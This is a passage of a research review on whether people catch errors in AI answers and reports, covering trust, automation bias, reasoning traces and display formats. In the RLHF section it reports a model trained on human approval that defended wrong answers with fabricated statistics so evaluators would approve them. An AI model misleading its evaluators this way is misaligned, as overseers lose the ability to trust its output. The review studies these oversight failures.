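Park and colleagues also found that assertive phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds of a reader flagging an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. That would lower a detection rate of 66%, for example, to about 54%. Readers' agreement with the verdict and their stated trust hardly changed, so a survey of trust would have missed the effect. The estimate combines sound and flawed explanations, so it does not show whether readers became worse at telling them apart or just less willing to flag anything.

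The evidence about fluency itself is weaker. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluent language and the way a text uses citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) explains this with an established theory that people judge a message by simple cues, such as fluency or apparent expertise, unless they are motivated and able to examine its content. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluency makes people defer more to AI. The idea is plausible, but hard to test with current models because nearly everything they write is fluent.

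Fabrications can also seem credible because they use familiar names and formats. Many of the false references in the NeurIPS audit did this, but the audit does not show whether any reviewers believed they were real.

### The response-length experiment

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a text's length affects how well people catch errors that are visible in it. They had 24 professionals judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking. One question asks whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption. Each answer contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven answers, the researchers put an error in the conclusion but left the analysis intact, so a reader could notice that the two didn't match.

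The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. The table gives the rates estimated by their statistical model and the d′ values calculated from those rates.

| Length | Wrong answers rejected | 95% interval | Correct answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 12.7–42.2% | 28.5% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54.2% | 36.2–71.3% | 18.9% | 1.0 |
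| Long | 30.7% | 16.9–49.1% | 20.5% | 0.3 |

People showed no ability to tell correct short answers from incorrect ones. They did best with medium-length answers, which Friedman and colleagues call a potential "sweet spot".

However, the evidence for an ideal length is weak. The seven wrong answers were spread over three groups, an average of fewer than three per group, so one unusually easy question could account for much of the difference. The researchers also used the lengths the model produced instead of writing each answer at three lengths. Steyvers and colleagues did vary length deliberately, and found that it changed people's confidence but not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

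More importantly, people often accepted a conclusion that its own argument did not support. Many participants wrote that the reasoning seemed sound but the conclusion contradicted it, and one described "a switch at the end". Still, people overall tended to accept the model's answer, even though the evidence of the error was in a text of at most 150 words and their only task was to judge whether the answer was right.

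### Training on human approval

Training could also make errors more convincing. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well with the reward model. If people approve of convincing errors, this process can reward the first model for producing them.

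Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers used two different reward models for this task. The other model wrote short programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

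| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so lack of effort does not explain the change. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one option and then switched to the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was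 correct. Some faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator had written for them.

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the experiment's code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. Training therefore strongly encouraged the model to sound correct while giving it little chance to learn to answer correctly. Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information.

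When the critics repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the apparent incentive to mislead disappeared. The incentive also disappeared with the newer model and shortened passages, so the original result may depend on the older model too. The critics did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, the other reward model or the programming task, where the software had also shortened about a third of the problem descriptions.

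The approval rates are still good evidence that people under time pressure accept many wrong answers, even with the source passage in front of them, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF made the answers more misleading. The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal practice.

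### The cost of looking things up

Doubting a claim helps only if the reader then checks it. If 1 claim in 20 is fabricated and each takes three minutes to look up, a reader who checks claims at random will spend an hour, on average, for each fabrication found. The reviewer in the earlier example flagged 24 of the 200 claims and was right about 5. Checking only the flagged claims would take about 14 minutes per fabrication found, but would miss the other 5 fabrications. Poor judgement about what to doubt therefore makes checking slower and less complete.

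Surveys suggest that many people don't check AI output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consulting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. In another survey, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees trusted the output without checking it. These surveys cover all kinds of use, including tasks where an error hardly matters, so researchers may well check more often.

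An experiment gives firmer evidence that effort matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 crowdworkers extracted figures from ten tables of emissions data, with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. The researchers had written the suggestions and planted four types of error that language models had made on the same kind of task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort, and those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. The table was available throughout, so participants could have caught the errors without searching for another source.

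Checking habits also differ between people. Lau and colleagues developed a 13-question scale of critical thinking in AI use, in six studies with 1,341 people in total. People with higher scores used more ways of verifying AI output and judged a chatbot's claims more accurately. This correlation does not show that teaching other people to verify more would make them as accurate as the high scorers.

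### Deciding against the machine

A reader who has found a reason to doubt a claim may still accept it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, long before language models, and later in medical decision-making.

Recent trials have found the same pattern with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic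 reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If all the harm came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings may have helped them spot the bad recommendations, but because half of the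 cases contained errors, being more suspicious of every recommendation could also have raised their scores.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine had crowdworkers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which specialists did something close to their real work found a much weaker effect or none. The doctors in the Pakistani trial were specialists, but they diagnosed fictional patients, so they may have been less careful than they are at work.

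Noticing an error can also have little effect on what people do, even when they don't overtrust the AI. The experts in *EduPanel* could partly tell planted errors from correct AI ratings, yet they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). Keeping one's own rating is a sound response when the AI's is wrong, but the similar rates suggest that what the experts noticed had little influence on what they changed.

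### Confidence and accuracy

Readers could make up for weak judgement by looking up everything they feel unsure about, but only if they feel unsure about the right things. In the multiple-choice tests by Steyvers and colleagues, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most of these people lacked specialist knowledge, and an expert might have better grounds for overruling the model.

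Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were that each output was correct. After RLHF, evaluators of the question-answering model were more often 100% confident in wrong answers. For the programs, most of the increase was at 75%, perhaps because evaluators knew the problems were hard. The payment scheme discouraged people from answering 50%, so these figures are not exact probabilities. Still, someone who feels certain about a wrong answer has no reason to look it up.

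### What each aid could address

A reasoning trace could help with both causes of missed errors. It might draw attention to a weak step behind a claim that looks sound in the finished text. If the trace is faithful, it might also show that a script failed or that a number was a guess.

An activity log is most useful for catching errors that leave no evidence in the text. If the agent's software records each run automatically, the log can show that an experiment failed or never took place, whatever the agent wrote in its report. The log is less useful for catching a faulty argument about real results, because the reader still has to notice the flaw.

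Source links make it easier to look things up, and can supply evidence that the text lacks when a claim concerns published work. They cannot show whether the agent ran its own experiment. They also don't help a reader who never clicks them, and a link that makes a claim look well supported could discourage readers from clicking.

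## Does reading the model's reasoning help people judge its answer?

A reasoning trace can help a reader judge an answer only if the reasoning behind wrong answers looks different from the reasoning behind right ones, and the reader notices the difference. Otherwise, the trace only makes the answer seem more or less credible. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this directly in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* and concluded that traces persuade people without informing them. Their figures are more favorable to traces than that conclusion suggests, but too imprecise to settle whether traces help.

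### The exam-problem experiment

The researchers wanted people who could follow a technical explanation but could not check the answer themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates online. They gave them problems from JEE-Bench, a set of maths, physics and chemistry questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. One is a multiple-choice question with four options for the value of an integral. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that displays its full trace.

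The experiment had five groups of 25 people. Everyone saw the problem and R1's answer. One group saw nothing else, and each of the others also saw one of these:

- the full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words, which GPT-4o-mini wrote
- a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 argued both for and against the answer

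Both kinds of explanation were written after the answer. For the one-sided kind, V3 was told to explain why R1's answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. The wrong ones were R1's own mistakes, not errors planted for the study. People earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct verdict. The design relies on people not looking anything up, which the researchers could not guarantee.

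### Better discrimination but no more errors caught

Palod and colleagues report how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives the false-alarm rate for right answers and the detection rate for wrong ones. The table shows both, with the d′ and c calculated from them. As before, a positive c means people leaned towards accepting answers.

| What people saw | Wrong answers flagged (H) | Right answers flagged (F) | d′ | c |
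|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Trace summary | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

People who saw only the answer were close to guessing, as the researchers had intended. People who saw the trace accepted 75.0% of the right answers instead of 60.4%, but they flagged almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones, an average of 1.8 out of four either way. Their discrimination was better, but they caught no more errors. In terms of the two bell curves, the trace made right answers less doubtful and left wrong answers as doubtful as before.

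Palod and colleagues describe the result differently. They call traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative" and write that both raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. That partly fits the one-sided explanation, which raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0% and of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%. It does not fit the trace, because people who saw it accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, almost the same as with the answer alone.

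The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, 43.6% with the summary, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation. The introduction states the opposite, that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust above the answer-only baseline. Palod and colleagues attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is probably true, but the baseline is meant to measure how well people judge answers without help, so if they make fewer of these mistakes with a trace, the trace has helped.

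They also write that only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, but the summary did this too, by 5.6 and 3.2 percentage points respectively.

False trust, like precision, depends on the share of wrong answers in the test. Guessing gives 50% false trust here, but if only 5% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, false trust would be 4.5% with the answer alone and 3.7% with the trace.

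All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 14 percentage points, well above the two-sided explanation's 7-point advantage and the one-sided explanation's 4-point disadvantage. The trace's 15-point effect on right answers is just large enough to distinguish from chance, but only if the judgments are treated as independent. They were not, because each person judged several answers and half of the judgments concerned four problems that everyone saw. Even if they had been independent, the trace's gain in d′ of about 0.4 would have a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.9, so it could be a real improvement in discrimination or chance. The experiment found no sign that the trace helped people catch more errors, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

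### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations, which they compare to peer review, where reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else weighs them. In their experiment, however, the two-sided explanation and the trace gave nearly the same d′ and differed mainly in response bias.

The formulas for d′ and c make it possible to estimate what would have happened without this difference. Rearranged, they give

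z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

If people who saw the trace had kept the same c as those who saw the answer alone (0.18), then with a d′ of 0.57 they would have flagged about 54% of the wrong answers and 32% of the right ones. These rates are almost exactly those for the two-sided explanation. The trace and the two-sided explanation may therefore have given people about the same amount of useful information, and the explanation's arguments against the answer may have kept people from also becoming more trusting. If a larger experiment confirmed this, it would be an advantage for readers who mainly fear missing an error.

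It is less clear how the arguments against an answer could help readers judge it. V3 had to write them for every answer without being told whether the answer was right. R1 solved the integral correctly, and V3's case against its solution was a list of possible slips, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one half. Someone could write a similar list for almost any calculation. Such a list helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it looks weaker when the answer is right. Otherwise it just reminds them that the model might be wrong, which a general warning could do more simply.

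The researchers also asked people whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People answered yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, even though these were written by a different model that had played no part in producing the answer. They answered yes for 72.4% of the two-sided explanations, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces.

People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. They caught about 16% of the wrong answers in the first case and 78% in the second, as calculated from the published rates. Palod and colleagues suggest that the more convincing an explanation is, the worse people become at spotting errors. But people rated the trace's helpfulness after giving their verdict on the answer. Someone who had just rejected an answer had good reason to call its reasoning unhelpful, so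 the verdict may have shaped the rating rather than the reverse.

### How well people knew the problem

Before seeing R1's answer, people said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows the share of verdicts that were right.

| Own knowledge of the problem | Answer alone | Trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
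| Knew the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best without reasoning, probably because they could compare R1's answer with their own. The top row is the least reliable, since few people claimed to know the answer to such hard problems. The 61.5% could come from as few as 13 verdicts, 8 of them correct.

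People who did not know the answer did better when they saw reasoning. Palod and colleagues conclude that two-sided explanations help unsure people most, and this holds for the middle row. But among people who could not solve the problem at all (the bottom row), those who saw the trace had the highest accuracy and the lowest rate of false trust, at 43.9% against 45.9% for the two-sided explanation. That two-point gap means little. More importantly, someone reading an AI report on an unfamiliar subject is most like the people in this bottom row. For them, every kind of reasoning beat the answer alone, but even the best result was only nine points above guessing.

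People without a firm view are also the easiest to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an unhelpful model persuaded people 61% of the time when they were not confident in their initial answer. The rate fell to 21% only when people were already very confident and also received feedback showing that the model was consistently unhelpful. Readers of research reports seldom have that much confidence or receive such feedback.

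### Solving problems with the reasoning on screen

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 559 people each had to solve ten logic problems themselves with a chatbot's help. The problems were in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw a full reasoning trace and could then press a button to see the answer. A third saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer. The researchers chose ten problems of which the models got five right, so anyone who copied every answer would score 5.

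| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| People's own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The summary raised trust but did not change performance, so this comparison does not support the idea that a summary helps people judge an answer. It is the cleanest comparison in the experiment because GPT-5 produced the answers in both groups, and summaries are what most people see in commercial products.

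People who saw the full trace performed clearly worse, but the trace may not be the cause. GPT-5 does not expose its full traces, so Fernandes and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b for this group instead. Both models scored five on the chosen problems, but one model's mistakes may have been more convincing. The layout also differed, because only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers expected this step to encourage independent thinking, which would make the group's poor result more striking, but they acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effects of the trace, the model and the layout.

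The scores also do not show whether lower results came from copying more wrong answers or overruling more right ones. People's descriptions of their approach suggest copying. About 35% of the full-trace group described using the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. In the full-trace group, 21% described forming their own answer first and then comparing it with the chatbot's, compared with 29% of the summary group. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one person asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

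People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in every group. It scored between 0.56 and 0.59 on the discrimination measure used by Steyvers and colleagues, where guessing scores 0.5. Scores were similar in their tests with older models. Neither form of reasoning changed the scores significantly.

### The fluency account of overconfidence

All three groups overestimated their scores by about two problems. Fernandes and colleagues explain this with processing fluency, the idea that people mistake the ease of taking in information for understanding it. A smooth, well-organised argument would make participants feel that they had worked through the problem when they had only read about it.

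To test this, the researchers used ratings of how interesting, exciting and novel the chatbot was. People who saw reasoning rated it higher, and people who rated it higher overestimated their scores more. The ratings still predicted overestimation after the researchers accounted for trust, but trust did not predict it after they accounted for the ratings.

The evidence for the account is fairly thin. The ratings explain only about a fifth of the difference in overestimation between the full-trace and answer-only groups. Both groups gave nearly the same estimate of their scores, 7.91 and 7.92, so the full-trace group overestimated more only because its members solved fewer problems. People also gave the ratings after finishing, so those who felt they had done well may have enjoyed the chatbot more because of that feeling. And an exciting text is not necessarily easy to read. The experiment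 does show that people who did worse with the full trace did not realize it.

### Flawed reasoning about simple facts

Exam problems test whether people can follow a calculation or an argument, but *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each of 68 people saw six answers with step-by-step reasoning, which contained a planted flaw in half of the cases. For Miami, the flawed reasoning placed the city in California but still concluded that it was not on the West Coast.

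People accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The drop shows that some people noticed the flaws and rejected the answer because of them. But in the Miami example the answer is right in both versions, so rejecting it is a mistake, and accepting it is correct even for someone who noticed the flaw. The experiment therefore measures how much flawed reasoning damages an answer's credibility, not how well people catch false answers.

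The researchers also varied a single sentence at the end of the reasoning. People accepted 96% of the answers when the sentence expressed confidence in the reasoning, 91% when there was no such sentence, and 84% when it expressed doubt. The 12-point difference between confidence and doubt was larger than the 8-point effect of an actual error. The researchers added the sentence to sound and flawed reasoning alike, so it carried no information about whether the reasoning was sound and could change only how readily people accepted the answers.

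It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when people clicked a button, but each format had only 22 or 23 people. Sun and colleagues did not test answers without reasoning, although they write that flawed reasoning lowered trust more than showing none would. Many participants commented that they went through the steps to decide how far to trust the answer. The acceptance rates suggest that this checking had at most a modest effect with questions this easy.

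### Reasoning that people like to read

People find raw reasoning traces unpleasant to read. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), 100 people rated several kinds of reasoning on five-point scales. R1's traces scored lowest for interpretability, at 3.39, and scored 4.59 for mental load. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared the same kinds of text and also found that R1's traces took more effort to read and caused more frustration than summaries, post-hoc explanations or algorithm-generated step-by-step reasoning.

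People do not always judge answers better with the reasoning format they prefer. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had 80 people judge a model's answers to school maths problems, half of which were real mistakes by the model. Some people saw ordinary reasoning, and others saw it divided into self-contained steps with clickable links between them. The second group found the reasoning easier to use and more useful, but judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% in the first group. This difference could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that people liked the redesign but it did not improve their judgement. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found a similar mismatch between what people preferred and what helped them, using reasoning with planted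 faulty steps.

Palod and colleagues' participants preferred the one-sided explanation, which had the lowest detection rate of the five conditions. A survey of users' preferences would therefore be a poor way to choose between displays.

### What the experiments agree on

Seeing a model's reasoning makes people more willing to accept its answer, but less consistently makes them better at judging it. The clearest evidence comes from *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), because its 752 participants sometimes had a good reason to overrule the AI.

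These people played hiring managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates, first alone and then after seeing a recommendation from an AI. For the first 20 candidates, they had the same information as the AI. For the other 20, they also saw a rating of how well the candidate's personality suited the job, which counted for more than any other factor. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

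| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Reading the model's reasoning made people more likely to agree with its answer in both halves. In the first half, this made them slightly more accurate, because the AI was better at the task than they were. In the second half, it kept them from making full use of what they knew. The effects are only a few points, but they show that greater acceptance can help or harm, depending on whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. Participants in the second half were in a similar position to a specialist who reads an AI report on their own field and has information that the model lacks.

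The other experiments only partly fit this pattern. In the exam-problem experiment, people accepted 57.3% of all answers when they saw the answer alone, 64.5% with the trace and 66.0% with the one-sided explanation. The summary and two-sided explanation barely changed overall acceptance. Fernandes and colleagues found that both the summary and the full trace increased trust. The evidence is divided on whether seeing the reasoning helps people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues' figures suggest that the trace helps, while Fernandes and colleagues found no benefit from a summary. Neither experiment shows a clear increase in the share of errors people catch when they see the model's reasoning.

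Giving the reasoning to another model to judge may not solve the problem. In one test in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted 63.8% of answers without the reasoning and 93.6% with it. The published error rates imply that the share of wrong answers it caught fell from about 43% to 9%. Larger models may well do better, but the result shows that seeing the reasoning can make models, as well as people, more likely to accept an answer.

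### From exam problems to fabricated facts

A wrong exam answer usually comes from faulty working, which is often in the trace, so a reader who finds the slip in the integral has found the error. An invented reference has no working behind it. If the trace merely repeats the false title, it reveals no more than the finished text does, and exam problems would overstate how much a trace helps. But a trace can also include a remark of a kind rarely found in exam traces, such as the hospital agent's that its script had failed and that "something like 18% would fit". Readers would need no expertise to understand that, so exam problems could also understate the benefit. Whether traces more often contain such remarks or just repeat the false claim depends on how faithful they are.

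The experiments with factual content do not fill this gap, because Sun and colleagues' participants could answer many of the questions from memory and Park and colleagues' participants could compare each explanation with an image. Park and colleagues' participants trusted the system less when the explanation contained fabricated content, rating their trust at 2.22 out of 7 instead of 3.23. But across all the explanations, trust varied mainly with whether they agreed with the model's verdict. That is a worrying sign for research reports, because readers may give the least scrutiny to fabricated results that confirm their expectations.

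An experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite, comes closer because it used general-knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. This again suggests a change in response bias, although Kim and colleagues did not test reasoning traces.

A report may also contain only a few fabrications, whereas half of the exam answers were wrong. Suppose 10 of a report's 200 claims are fabricated, and a reader flags claims at the rates in the exam-problem experiment. With the finished text alone, the reader would catch about 5 fabrications and wrongly flag 75 sound claims. With the trace, the reader would catch the same 5 and wrongly flag about 48. At three minutes per check, the trace would save about 80 minutes of needless checking, minus the time spent reading it. This estimate is optimistic because each exam problem came with its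 own trace. A research agent may produce one very long trace for the whole report, and the reader would first have to find the passage behind each claim.

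## Finding the faulty step in displayed reasoning

In the exam-problem experiment, people judged whether an answer was right, but in other experiments they check the reasoning itself. Researchers plant a mistake in one step of a short worked solution, then ask people whether it contains an error and, if so, where. The evidence is on the screen, so a careful reader who understands the subject can find the mistake. Even a missing step leaves a visible gap between the steps on either side.

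Detection rates from these experiments are a best case, because the task is much easier than checking a research report. People know that they are looking for errors, the solutions are short, and the problem contains everything needed to check them. A real trace may also show no sign of what went wrong.

### Four displays of the same solution

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested 125 students at two US universities on solutions to grade-school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions of four to seven steps, all in one of four displays:

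- plain text
- interactive text, which revealed one step at a time
- pseudo-code, which set out each step like a line in a computer program
- a graph, which showed each number in a box and drew lines between the boxes for the calculations

The three interactive displays also showed the problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity the same colour throughout.

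| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so someone who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, better than any group. A display that only made students more suspicious would also have raised their scores.

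The accuracy formula still gives a range for the detection rate, H. Nine in ten solutions were wrong, so accuracy is 0.9H + 0.1(1 − F), where F is the false-alarm rate. Since F must be between 0% and 100%, H was between 71% and 82% with plain text and between 84% and 95% with the graph. The students who saw the graph caught more errors, but these figures don't show whether they also raised more false alarms. Each student saw only one sound solution, or about 31 per display, which is too few to estimate F well.

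The location rate is more informative because suspicion alone does little to raise it. A student who flags a solution and guesses the step will be right at most a quarter of the time. To gain 19 points by guessing, the graph group would have had to flag at least 76 percentage points more of the faulty solutions than the plain-text group. That was impossible because the plain-text group had already flagged about three quarters of them, so the graph must have helped students find the errors.

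Zhou and colleagues defend the uneven mix by arguing that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions and tired the students. But it would have needed 18 only if every student had to see all nine types of planted error. They could have balanced a test of ten by showing each student only a few of the types.

The published statistics also contain a mistake. The paper gives the same test result, a value of 13.12 with p = 0.004, for differences in accuracy, location and time. Three different sets of measurements would almost never produce the same value, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The paper reports separate figures for comparisons between pairs of displays. In these, plain text was significantly worse than each interactive display for accuracy and location, but no two displays differed significantly in time. The interactive displays did not differ significantly in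 accuracy, so the graph's lead over the other two may be chance.

One of the nine error types was "hallucination", and according to an appendix, the display made no significant difference to accuracy for this type or any other. Zhou and colleagues infer that interactive displays help with errors in general, not just particular types. But each student saw only one error of each type, so the experiment would usually have missed even a 12-point difference, the size of the overall gap between plain text and the graph. It therefore does not show whether these displays help people notice invented content. Also, a reader can check an invented number in a maths problem against the problem statement, but has to search to check an invented reference in a report.

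### Highlights that make answers more convincing

*HoT* (2025) inspired the colours in these displays, though highlights made people in that study worse at catching errors. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes each to judge answers to maths and reading questions. Half of the answers in the pool were models' own mistakes. Some students saw ordinary reasoning, and others saw the same reasoning with coloured highlights that linked its facts to the question.

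Students caught 54.8% of the wrong answers with highlights and 72.2% without them. They wrongly rejected 15.5% of the right answers with highlights and 21.2% without. The highlights therefore made them more trusting, and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from about 1.4 to 1.1). Students took about a quarter less time with highlights, so they may have checked less.

If nine in ten answers had been wrong, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, these rates would give 58% accuracy with highlights and 73% without. Colour alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the interactive displays worked better than plain text.

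### Six ways of writing out the reasoning

Lim and colleagues compared six formats for reasoning, which they produced by giving GPT-5 different instructions. Fifty people each saw one problem in all six formats and checked each version for errors. Some versions contained a single planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and others had none.

The table gives the number of verdicts behind each percentage. The location rate covers only people who named a particular step as faulty.

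| Format | Errors noticed | Faulty step located | False alarms | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without worked reasoning | 96.2% (25/26) | 60.0% (15/25) | 12.5% (3/24) | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 91.7% (22/24) | 95.5% (21/22) | 7.7% (2/26) | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 93.5% (43/46) | 73.2% (30/41) | 12.5% (13/104) | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 95.8% (23/24) | 57.1% (12/21) | 19.2% (5/26) | 13 |
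| Series of smaller questions | 92.3% (24/26) | 90.5% (19/21) | 20.8% (5/24) | 11 |
| General template, then solution | 96.3% (26/27) | 52.2% (12/23) | 17.4% (4/23) | 7 |

People in this study noticed nearly all of the errors in every format, with a d′ between 2.2 and 2.9, compared with only about 0.6 for people who saw the trace in the exam-problem experiment. One reason for the difference may be that people in this study saw the same problem six times, so anyone who had already read a sound version could notice that a faulty one disagreed with it. This would explain why they noticed 96% of the errors even when the answer came without worked reasoning.

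The formats differed much more in how often people found the faulty step. Plain text did best, while the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst. People found the faulty step in 88% of all the faulty solutions shown in plain text and 50% of those shown with a plan first. These totals include solutions where people missed the error or did not name a step.

An invented example shows how a plan could make the faulty step harder to find. A clinic sends one reminder to each of 240 patients. A quarter of the reminders go to wrong numbers, and half of the patients who receive one reply, so the correct number of replies is 90. In both solutions below, the planted error changes "a quarter" to "a third".

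| Plain steps | Plan, then solution |
|---|---|
| 1. The clinic sends 240 reminders. | 1. Plan: find the third of the reminders that go to wrong numbers. |
| 2. A third go to wrong numbers, so 240 ÷ 3 = 80 are lost. | 2. Plan: subtract these from 240 and halve the result. |
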